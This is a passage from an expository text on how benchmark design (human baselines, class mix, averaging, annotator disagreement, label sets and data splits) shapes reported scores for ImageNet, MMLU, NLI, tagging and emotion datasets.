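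In 2010 and 2011 the organisers had also calculated a hierarchical error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it in 2012, the year the 90 breeds came in, because it ranked the entries in the same order as top-5 error. That is a good reason when comparing programs with one another, but a weaker one when comparing programs with people, who often know that an animal is a dog and only get the breed wrong.

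Russakovsky and colleagues measured human error under the five-guess rule. They built a web page that showed an image beside the 1,000 class names, each with 13 example pictures. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that won in 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong.

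Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of these. The study could therefore have reported "human error" as 12.0% for a beginner, 5.1% for a practised annotator, or 2.4% for a pair credited whenever either was right. The 5.1% figure rests on the largest sample, and it became the standard.

The first annotator made about 76 mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 of them (37%) to fine distinctions between similar dogs, monkeys, snakes or birds, compared with only 7 of GoogLeNet's 102 mistakes. Without these mistakes, the error rates would have been 3.2% for the annotator and 6.3% for GoogLeNet. The annotator made another 18 mistakes because they had not thought of the right class, so the human error rate partly depends on how well somebody has memorised the list of classes.

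### The announcements of 2015

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% from six networks combined. The paper's title included the phrase "surpassing human-level performance", and its text described the result as the first published to do so on this challenge. Soon afterwards, *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported an error of 4.82% and also noted that this was more accurate than the estimate for people.

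Both are threshold claims, and the threshold is one annotator's error rate of 5.1%. The annotator labelled only 1,500 of the 100,000 test images that the programs labelled. This sample seems to have been about as hard as the full set, since GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on the sample and 6.7% on the full set. But with only 1,500 images, the annotator's error rate has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The two programs beat it by 0.16 and 0.28 points, which is too little to show that they were better than even this one annotator.

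The class mix also helped the programs. Kaiming He and colleagues noted that programs may be better at fine distinctions, such as telling apart the 120 dog breeds. Their system recognised a dog breed, the komondor, and a bird, the coucal, that most people could not name, and it made no top-5 errors in 113 classes. Yet it missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. They warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories like those of PASCAL VOC.

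### Five people and the best model of 2020

A human baseline from a single annotator is not very reliable. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year producing a better one with five trained people, all co-authors. ImageNet-1k has five classes of turtle, so under the five-guess rule, a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five and always score. The study replaced this rule with multi-label accuracy. To find the valid labels, three co-authors reviewed the predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images.

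The five then trained on the classes they found difficult, including dogs, monkeys and insects. They wrote a labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. For the test itself, each of them labelled 1,000 images from the validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, at a median of 26 seconds per image. The best model in the comparison was FixRes, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. This table gives multi-label accuracy on the validation images:

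| | All classes (%) | Without dogs (%) | Objects only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Human E | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Rank of FixRes among the six | 4th | 5th | 6th |

FixRes beats two of the five people on the full list and none of them on objects. Its accuracy hardly changes from column to column, while the people's scores rise by 3.3 points on average when only objects remain. Accuracy on the dogs alone, estimated from the first two columns, is about 92% for FixRes and between 75% and 86% for the people.

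Removing any 118 classes would change the scores a little, so Shankar and colleagues removed random sets of that size 1,000 times. Every random removal changed the scores less than removing the dogs did. Faulty labels probably don't explain why people had trouble with dogs. Shankar and colleagues consider ImageNet's dog labels good, because they often come from captions by the dogs' owners. Some breeds may still be impossible to tell apart in a photograph. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The 27 images that all 72 models got wrong were mostly of objects, including a cup and a nail.

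All five people also scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman performance were made. Those claims therefore don't hold for properly trained people when any valid label counts as correct. They might hold for untrained people, since the second annotator of 2014 got 12.0% wrong after practicing on 100 images. Three of the five had seen the test images while preparing the labels, which could have raised their scores, but they waited six months before taking the test. The other two, D and E, had never seen the images and still beat FixRes.

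### How a different mix would change the winner

Models soon improved enough that many of their remaining "mistakes" were answers nobody had reviewed. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined ViT-3B, a large Google classifier, on the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. A panel of five reviewed all 676 of its apparent mistakes. In one case, the model had labelled a plain yellow car "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what its taxis look like, and accepted the answer.

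The panel decided that 298 of the 676 answers (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or debatable or the recorded label was faulty. This raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The new figure may be slightly too high, because the panel did not look for images on which the model had agreed with a wrong label. About 41% of the 378 remaining mistakes were major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong.

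Vasudevan and colleagues then compared the model with Human E on the 1,000 validation images from the earlier study, using the updated labels for both:

| | All classes (%) | Organisms (%) | Objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |

With organisms at 41% of the classes, the weighted averages are

Human E: 0.41 × 95.4 + 0.59 × 99.0 = 97.5

ViT-3B: 0.41 × 97.4 + 0.59 × 98.1 = 97.8

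The human figure differs from the published 97.4, probably because of rounding or a slightly different split in the sample. The model is 2.0 points ahead on organisms and 0.9 behind on objects, so it leads overall only when the weight of organisms is above

0.9 / (2.0 + 0.9) = 0.31

The person would score higher than the model on a list with fewer than about 310 organism classes. If organisms made up 20% of the classes, for example, the person would score 98.3% and the model 98.0%, even though neither would be any better or worse at recognising anything.

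The 90 dog breeds added in 2012 are almost enough to account for the model's lead. If all the classes they replaced were objects, undoing the change would leave 320 organism classes and bring the two scores within 0.03 points of each other. The person would probably score higher, because removing dogs would also raise human accuracy on the remaining organisms.

This calculation shows how sensitive the ranking is to the mix of classes, but 31% is only a rough figure. The person's lead on objects is about five images out of 590, and the model's lead on organisms is about eight out of 410, so a few different photographs could move the break-even point a long way.

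Vasudevan and colleagues also tested Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, which scored 98.4% on organisms and 98.8% on objects. It trails Human E by only 0.2 points on objects and leads by 3.0 on organisms, so the break-even share of organisms falls to about 6%. Whether a model beats the best of these five people on ImageNet's classes therefore depended on the mix for ViT-3B, but Greedy Soups would win under almost any plausible mix. A zoologist or a dog breeder might still score higher on organisms than these five people did.

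### Subjects of unequal size in MMLU

Language-model tests have the same problem. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists the number of test questions in each subject, 14,042 in all. Professional law has 1,534, about as many as the fifteen smallest subjects combined (1,535) and more than the five mathematics and statistics subjects combined (1,064).

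A micro average of the results gives every question equal weight, so subjects with more questions count for more. The other common summary, a macro average, gives each of the 57 subjects the same weight, about 1.8%.

| Subject | Questions | Weight in micro average (%) | Weight in macro average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
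| Professional psychology | 612 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Each of the ten smallest subjects | 100 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) points out that the professional law questions focus on US law without clearly distinguishing between jurisdictions. More than a tenth of MMLU's micro average therefore depends largely on American law, which is hard to justify if the benchmark is meant to measure general knowledge.

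A model's accuracy can vary enormously between subjects. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, got 82% of the astronomy questions right and 31% of those in abstract algebra. One might therefore expect the two averages to differ a great deal, but they need not. The difference between them is

micro − macro = Cov(n_g, a_g) / n̄

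where n_g is the number of questions in subject g, a_g the model's accuracy in it, and n̄ the mean number of questions per subject. The covariance is positive if the model tends to do better in large subjects and negative if it tends to do worse. If size and accuracy are unrelated, the two averages agree however unequal the subjects are.

In the one direct comparison available here, the micro and macro averages were nearly equal. Feinn (2024), in *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, ran MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and got a micro average of 66.6% and a macro average of 67.03%. Feinn was trying to reproduce Meta's published macro average of 73.02%. The choice of average changed the score by about 0.4 points, while other differences in procedure accounted for a gap of about 6 points.

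Small differences in score can still hide changes in ranking, because two models may be good at different subjects. Suppose models X and Y start with identical scores, and developers then improve X by 10 points in professional law and Y by 10 points in each of the ten smallest subjects, which include computer security and medical genetics.

| | Gain in micro average (points) | Gain in macro average (points) |
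|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Model Y | 0.71 | 1.75 |

X leads on the micro average and Y on the macro average. Anyone publishing an MMLU score should therefore say which average it is. Meta's *eval details* for Llama 3.1, for example, give macro averages unless otherwise noted and list the micro averages separately.

The macro average still depends on how the designer divided the material into subjects. MMLU has three law subjects and at least eight on medicine and health, such as anatomy, virology and nutrition. Switching from micro to macro averaging cuts the weight of law from 12.6% to 5.3% and raises that of medicine and health from 11.7% to 14.0%. ImageNet-1k already gives every class the same number of images, but dogs still make up 12% of the score because the organisers split them into so many classes.

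*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which analyses the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU, argues that raw totals are not a fair summary when subjects have such different numbers of questions. It acknowledges, however, that suitable weights are hard to choose because the questions behave so differently across subjects. Fitting a single statistical scale of ability to all the questions does not solve the problem, because the largest subjects would dominate that scale too. For ImageNet, Shankar and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of reporting accuracy separately for dogs, other animals and objects. Readers can then apply the weights that suit their purpose.

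## Label sets settled by agreement: word classes, text inference and emotions

ImageNet took its labels from a dictionary, but many other benchmarks use a much shorter list that a few people drew up for the task. Annotators must choose one of these labels for each judgement. When they disagree, designers usually record the majority's choice as the correct answer (the "gold label") and ignore the other votes. A system that gives a minority answer then gets no credit, even if two out of five annotators chose it.

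### Thirty-six classes of word

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that assigns each word in a text to a grammatical class, such as adverb or plural noun. The usual test for English taggers comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated American English that a team at the University of Pennsylvania built between 1989 and 1996.

The Treebank team started from the older Brown Corpus's 87 simple tags. Later projects had mostly lengthened that list, in one case to 197 tags, to give every class of words with distinct grammatical behaviour its own tag. *Building a large annotated corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) explains why the team cut Brown's list to 36, plus 12 tags for punctuation and currency symbols. The team had statistical programs in mind, and these cannot learn much about rare tags. They mostly removed distinctions that a user could recover from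 elsewhere. For example, Brown had special tags for forms of "be", "do" and "have", but the words themselves show which verb is used. Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions now share a tag because the Treebank's sentence diagrams show whether a clause follows. Having fewer tags also reduced inconsistencies, such as Brown's annotators tagging "here" sometimes as an adverb and sometimes as a "nominal adverb" in identical contexts.

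These are good reasons, but the choice of tags still affects the scores. A tagger tested on the Treebank does not have to distinguish the "before" in "before lunch" from the one in "before we ate". The Treebank also makes some distinctions that Brown does not, such as separating infinitives from present-tense verbs that look the same. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini report in *The Penn Treebank* that PARTS, a tagger from AT&T Bell Labs that used its own version of the Brown tags, got 3–5% of words wrong by its own tags. Converting its output to Treebank tags added about 4 points of error, because PARTS did not make some of the distinctions that the Treebank required. Later taggers built for the Treebank tags had error rates of 2–6%. Comparing those rates with the converted PARTS output would have overstated the progress made by the newer taggers, because part of their advantage came from matching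 the label set.

The Treebank's written guidelines settle most doubtful cases, with one page on telling nouns from verbs and three on telling adjectives from verbs. Where doubt remained, Marcus and colleagues let annotators give a word two tags, such as "adjective or noun", to avoid forcing arbitrary decisions. The designers therefore took more care over uncertainty than the phrase "36 tags" suggests.

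They also ran an experiment that helps explain where the idea of a "97% human limit" on tagging came from. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged some texts by hand and corrected the output of PARTS on others. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when tagging by hand and on 4.1% when correcting. Much of the disagreement in the corrected texts came from one text that contained a placeholder symbol for chemical formulas. The guidelines did not cover this symbol, so each annotator made up a rule. Without that text, disagreement fell to 3.5%, and the annotators' error rate against a carefully checked reference version was 3.4%.

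A limit of about 97% therefore depends partly on the annotation procedure. The same people using the same tags agreed on about 93% of words when they tagged by hand and more than 96% when they corrected a program's tags. Accepting the same suggestions may explain some of this increase, but it cannot explain all of it, because correcting also brought the annotators closer to the reference version. However, that reference was itself a corrected conversion of older Brown tags.

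By 2011, taggers got about 97.3% of words right, which sounds close to perfect. But they got every word right in only 56% of sentences. The two figures are consistent, because if errors are independent, a 21-word sentence is entirely correct with probability

0.973²¹ ≈ 0.56

Better learning algorithms seemed unlikely to remove many of the remaining errors. Clearer tag definitions and more consistent annotation were more promising, but their benefit is limited because some words don't fit neatly into any class on a short list. Annotators can use a convention to agree on a tag for such a word without having a linguistic reason for it.

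Not every remaining error is due to the labels, though. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* collects sentences, originally from Wiktionary, on which at least one of four standard taggers fails. Many of these sentences turned out to be rather straightforward. The set was selected for failures, so it doesn't measure how common they are, but it does show that a tagger near the supposed human limit can still make mistakes that few people would.

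### How inference came to have three labels

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise, such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing", and decides whether a hypothesis, such as "Some men are playing a sport", follows from it. Researchers have used the task as a general test of whether a system understands language.

The Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, which made text inference popular, began in 2005 with two answers, yes and no. The organisers counted a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader of the premise would infer that it was most likely true. They called this definition "clearly not mature yet", according to the history in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Some linguists wanted stricter rules about how much background knowledge a reader could use. Christopher Manning of Stanford disagreed, arguing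 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and later datasets mostly follow this approach.

In a 2007 pilot, Manning, Dan Moldovan and Ellen Voorhees introduced a third answer by splitting "no" into "contradicts" and "unknown". According to the Stanford NLP Group's page for the pilot, the organisers wanted systems to distinguish a text that leaves a claim open from one that shows it to be false. Anyone who uses such a system to check facts would want this distinction. The next challenge adopted the three-way split.

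It also made the scores less stable. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, had two judges label each of the 800 pairs in the pilot's test set, and they agreed on 83%. With different judges, a system's accuracy could in theory have changed by 17 points. The largest change she observed was 6.3 points, but that was enough to change the ranking of the 12 entries. The top two swapped places when one set of judges' raw labels was used as the answer key.

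Voorhees considered writing stricter rules but warned against doing so just for consistency, because "reasonable people do disagree about entailment". Another option was to record "unknown" whenever the judges disagreed. Under that rule the first five entries kept their places, but the sixth fell to eleventh, and three entries that gave "unknown" as their default answer moved up. The rule also gives "unknown" two meanings, since it would cover both pairs that everyone considers open and pairs that one judge considers settled. The neutral label was similarly mixed in the dataset of *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017). On average, only two of the five original annotators had chosen neutral for items whose final label was neutral, and the other three had split between entailment and contradiction.

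### Labels as writing instructions

The early test sets had fewer than a thousand pairs each, too few to train neural networks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 online workers saw the captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

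SNLI's use of photo captions solved a real problem in deciding what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, hardly anything is a contradiction. If they always assume it, then "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment. When both sentences describe one photograph, it is natural to assume a shared scene, and this is probably the best defence of SNLI's scheme.

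The drawback is that workers wrote the hypotheses to fit the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor that draws on more kinds of text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

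Workers under time pressure took shortcuts that left clues to the label. They often wrote false sentences by adding a negation, so "nobody" and "no" point to contradiction. So do "sleeping", because it conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many captions are about dogs. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones like "animal". Neutral sentences often add a purpose or a cause, which makes them longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, where the example for "Two dogs are running through a field" used "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral.

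To find out how much the clues had helped serious systems, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then retested three leading models of the time:

| Model | All of SNLI (%) | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
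| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

The best model's accuracy drops from 86.5% to 72.7% on the hard items, which badly weakens the claim about how well models perform, but the ranking stays the same. The drop may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the hard items include sentences whose wording points to the wrong label, and a model might do better on a test with no clues at all. Gururangan and colleagues also note that the easy items are not wrong and that many involve real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal. Deleting them creates new clues. For instance, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is something else.

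Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also succeed on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI for a model that sees only the hypothesis.

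### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the SNLI pairs, including the whole test set. With the writer's own label, each of these pairs had five votes, and three were enough for a gold label. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs. Bowman and colleagues left the 2% without a majority out of their experiments and treated a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous vote.

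This affects what a human score means. If a share pᵢ of people choose the winning label on item i, one person picked at random will have an expected accuracy of

(1/n) × Σ pᵢ

Individual SNLI annotators agreed with the gold label 89.0% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the gold label. A model that always predicts the majority label would score 100%, so it could beat the typical annotator by a wide margin without drawing better inferences.

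A vote is a good solution if disagreement comes from carelessness, because more votes will then cancel out the errors. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether it does by asking 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs from five inference datasets on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, they had an average of 39 ratings per pair. If people are making noisy estimates of one true answer, their ratings should form a single hump. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore fitted one model with a single hump and another that could have several, and checked which better predicted ratings they had held back.

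For most pairs, one hump was enough to describe the ratings. But 20% had a substantial second hump, which generally helped to predict the held-back ratings, so it was not an accident of the sample. In one such case, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. In a further experiment, the variance of ratings rose as raters were given more context, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. It should have fallen if the raters had disagreed because they were imagining different circumstances. But longer texts are also more tiring to judge, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory.

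In their study, BERT, a leading language model of the time, matched the original labels on 89% of the 100 SNLI pairs, while the new raters' majority label matched on only 79%. Some of the gap probably comes from converting sliding-scale ratings into three labels. But BERT had also been trained on SNLI, so part of its advantage may have come from learning SNLI's conventions, as some image classifiers had learned ImageNet's.

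In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on an existing dataset with 100 votes per item. The larger vote changed the majority label on 32% of the MultiNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. The dataset's items are harder than average, so the rates for the full MultiNLI and SNLI datasets are probably much lower. One MultiNLI item has the premise "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". Entailment got 66 votes, neutral 32 and contradiction 2. MultiNLI records neutral, so when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B chose entailment, its answer was scored as wrong.

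An error like this is quite likely with five votes. If five people drawn from that population had voted, neutral would have won at least three votes about 19% of the time. MultiNLI, like SNLI, counts the writer's label as one of the five. If the writer meant the sentence to be neutral, only two of the other four had to agree, which raises the probability to 38%.

Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the model's supposed mistakes on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in all of them. Using the 100-vote majority label raised the model's accuracy on these items from 64.0% to 69.7%. It also put Llama 3.1 70B ahead of Mixtral 8x22B, but only by half a point.

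### Scoring against all the answers

A larger vote still produces a single winner. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose that a model should instead predict how people's answers divide. Madaan and colleagues measure this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of human answers, Q the probabilities the model gives to the labels, and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ × Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

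The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose that two models answer the question about Liddy's campaign:

| | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) | JSD from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Model B | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0.006 |

Both models are wrong by MultiNLI's label and right by the 100-vote majority, so they score the same on accuracy under either answer key. Measured by divergence, model B's predictions match how people read the sentence much more closely.

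Madaan and colleagues found that, by this measure, larger models came closer to the human distribution than smaller ones, but every model they tested was still much further from it than two groups of people were from each other. A model can therefore score near the maximum accuracy and still be poor at identifying which questions have no settled answer.

This kind of scoring needs dozens of votes per item, and some of those votes will be careless mistakes that no model should imitate. A model's probabilities may also reflect its uncertainty about the right label rather than predict how people will vote. People largely agreed on most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, so a single label loses little information there. The extra votes are most useful on disputed items, which are also the ones likely to determine which of two strong models scores higher.

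### Six emotions

Datasets of facial expressions commonly use six labels (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), often with "neutral" as a seventh. The six come from the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman. From the late 1960s, he and his collaborators showed photographs of posed faces to people in several countries, including communities in Papua New Guinea that had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to match the faces to emotion words or short stories. People chose the expected match more often than chance, and Ekman concluded that some expressions are universal. His list gave computer scientists a small set of classes backed by psychological research. FER2013, a widely used dataset from a 2013 competition, collected faces by searching the web for emotion-related words, so each image's candidate label came from a search query, as in ImageNet.

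*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary substantially between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation, and the same facial movements can accompany different emotions. Raters also agree more when they pick from a short list of emotion words than when they describe a face in their own words, so some of the apparent consensus comes from the list.

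Made-up numbers show how far this can separate a benchmark score from the claim people draw from it. Suppose that people are angry in 10% of the moments a camera records, that they scowl in 30% of those moments, and that they also scowl in 5% of the others, perhaps from concentration. The probability that a scowling person is angry is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

If annotators label every scowl "anger", a program that detects scowls perfectly will score 100% on that class. But it will be wrong about 60% of the people it calls angry and miss 70% of the times people are angry.

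The six emotion labels are easier to defend if the benchmark is meant to measure how a face looks to other people. An animator might want to know that, and a system that predicts viewers' answers would be enough. An employer or a police force that wants to know what somebody feels needs other evidence, such as what the person reports or what has just happened to them. Collecting more votes, or scoring against all of them, doesn't supply that evidence, because viewers who agree that a face looks angry may all be wrong about the person. A fuller record of judgements does improve a natural language inference test, because there readers' judgements define the right answer.

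## Standard splits and small default subsets

Once the answers are recorded, a designer has to separate the items a system may learn from and the items that will test it, because a system can get an item right by remembering it. Researchers divide the data into three parts. The system learns from the training part. Its developers compare settings on the development part, or validation set, and score the finished system on the test part, which should have played no role in building it. A large dataset can be divided in countless ways, and scores vary slightly between them. A standard split is the one division that everybody uses.

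### One division of the Wall Street Journal

Part-of-speech taggers for English usually train and test on the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. Researchers divide these by section number (tokens are words and punctuation marks):

| Part | Sections | Sentences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 00–18 | 38,219 | 912,344 |
| Development | 19–21 | 5,527 | 131,768 |
| Test | 22–24 | 5,462 | 129,654 |

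*We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) traces the division to a 2002 paper by Michael Collins on training methods for taggers. The section boundaries have no linguistic meaning, but anyone comparing a new tagger with Collins's had a good reason to keep them.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) makes a good case for fixing a split. It describes a collection of datasets for classifying time series such as heartbeats. Suppose a researcher reprograms a published method and gets a slightly lower accuracy. If each researcher divided the data at random, the gap could be due to chance or a bug. If both used the same split and the method involves no randomness, the two results should match exactly, so any gap points to a mistake. This was especially useful when few researchers shared their code. Dau and colleagues meant the single split as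 a minimum check and did not rule out testing on other splits as well.

### Twenty other divisions

Gorman and Bedrick tested whether the ranking of taggers depends on the split. They chose nine taggers from a public list of the best results, but three did not compile or run properly. They trained the other six on the standard split and got accuracies equal or close to the published ones, with the same ranking.

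They used McNemar's test to check whether each lead could be luck. The test counts only the tokens that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. If two taggers are equally good, each should get about half of these tokens right, as in a series of coin tosses. The test gives the probability that coin tosses would produce a result at least as lopsided as the real one. On the standard split, every difference between two taggers was significant at the usual 5% level.

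Gorman and Bedrick then made 20 random splits of about the same proportions, retrained all six taggers on each, and repeated the test with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of trials. They did the same with OntoNotes, which includes much of the same text with tags re-annotated for quality. The table gives each tagger's lead over the next best on the standard split, and the number of random splits on which that lead was significant:

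| Comparison | Lead on standard split (points) | Significant, original tags (of 20) | Significant, re-annotated (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking holds up on random splits, including the overall gain of 1.28 points between TnT (2000) and Flair (2018). The exception is the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which comes to about 170 of the 129,654 test tokens. NLP4J's lead over Stanford was smaller on the standard split but significant on nearly every random split, so the size of a lead on the standard split was a poor guide to whether it would reappear on random ones.

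Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger's advantage came from overfitting to the standard split. They suggest this can happen unintentionally. Researchers rarely publish a tagger that fails to beat the record on sections 22–24, so the published winners will include some that happen to suit those sections. The risk is greatest when all systems are close to the maximum score and real differences are small.

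That conclusion may be slightly too strong for the original tags. The Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on only two of those 20 splits, so it could have a real advantage that was too small to pass the stricter threshold. But on the re-annotated text, it did worse on 14 of 20. Which tagger does better therefore depends on both the split and the annotation.

In a follow-up, *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) used cross-validation, which divides the data into equal parts and tests on each in turn. They ran 20 rounds with ten parts each and estimated an 82% probability that the two taggers are practically equivalent in accuracy. But they treated any difference under about 0.2 points as equivalent, so a real lead of 0.13 points would have counted. They also estimated a 77% probability that Stanford is better on words missing from the training data, which suggests that the taggers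 differ in that skill.

### New text

All six taggers tended to score slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick think this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, for example, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and only once in the test part. Shuffling spreads the sentences of such an article across both parts, so much of the test vocabulary also appears in the training part. Bledsoe avoided a similar problem in 1959 by testing his program on writers whose characters were not in its training data.

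Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits therefore make systems look too good, as standard splits do. They compared several ways of dividing the data with entirely new samples from similar sources. To allow for differences in difficulty, they reported how much of a simple baseline's error a system removes:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

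where p_s is the system's performance and p_b that of random guessing. Their tagger scored 0.961 on the standard split and 0.962 on random splits. Testing on only the longest sentences gave 0.960, and a split designed to make the test part as unlike the training part as possible gave 0.944. On new text, from the Xinhua news agency, the tagger scored 0.927.

Testing on new text also changed a ranking, which no number of random splits of the Wall Street Journal would have revealed. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the component that chooses tags for a whole sentence jointly, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the Xinhua text.

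Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators could explain the tagging results. That explanation doesn't apply to their other tasks, some of which showed much larger drops. In one, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. It scored 0.808 on random splits and 0.450 on sentences from a different collection of books. People who use such a system would expect it to handle both collections, even if the second could be called a different task. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets, or deliberately difficult splits where new data are too expensive.

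Researchers can still use random splits to answer Gorman and Bedrick's question of whether one tagger's lead over another depends on which Wall Street Journal sentences are in the test set. To find out whether the lead holds for other newspapers, they have to annotate text from those newspapers.

### How much repeated splitting helps

Many datasets are so small that the choice of split matters far more than it does for taggers. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, report that more than half of the most popular datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 items. They studied how much is gained by splitting the same data repeatedly and averaging the scores. The variance of an average over K random splits is

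Var = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × τ

where σ² is the variance of the score from a single split and τ the covariance between two splits, which is positive when their errors tend to go in the same direction because they reuse the same items. More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches τ, so repeated splitting cannot fully replace new data. It helped more than the usual rules of thumb predict, though. On real medical images and Yelp reviews, 20 splits could make a score as precise as a single split with up to about 11 times as many test items.

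Using a single split can also change which model comes first. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. BERT had slightly higher average accuracy, but a single split put it first in only 24% of runs. XLM-RoBERTa usually did better but occasionally failed to learn the task, which pulled its average down. A larger test set did not help, because a single training run usually does not fail. Averaging over 20 splits put BERT first in 56% of runs, still far from reliable. Someone who can train several times and keep the best result might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa despite its lower average.

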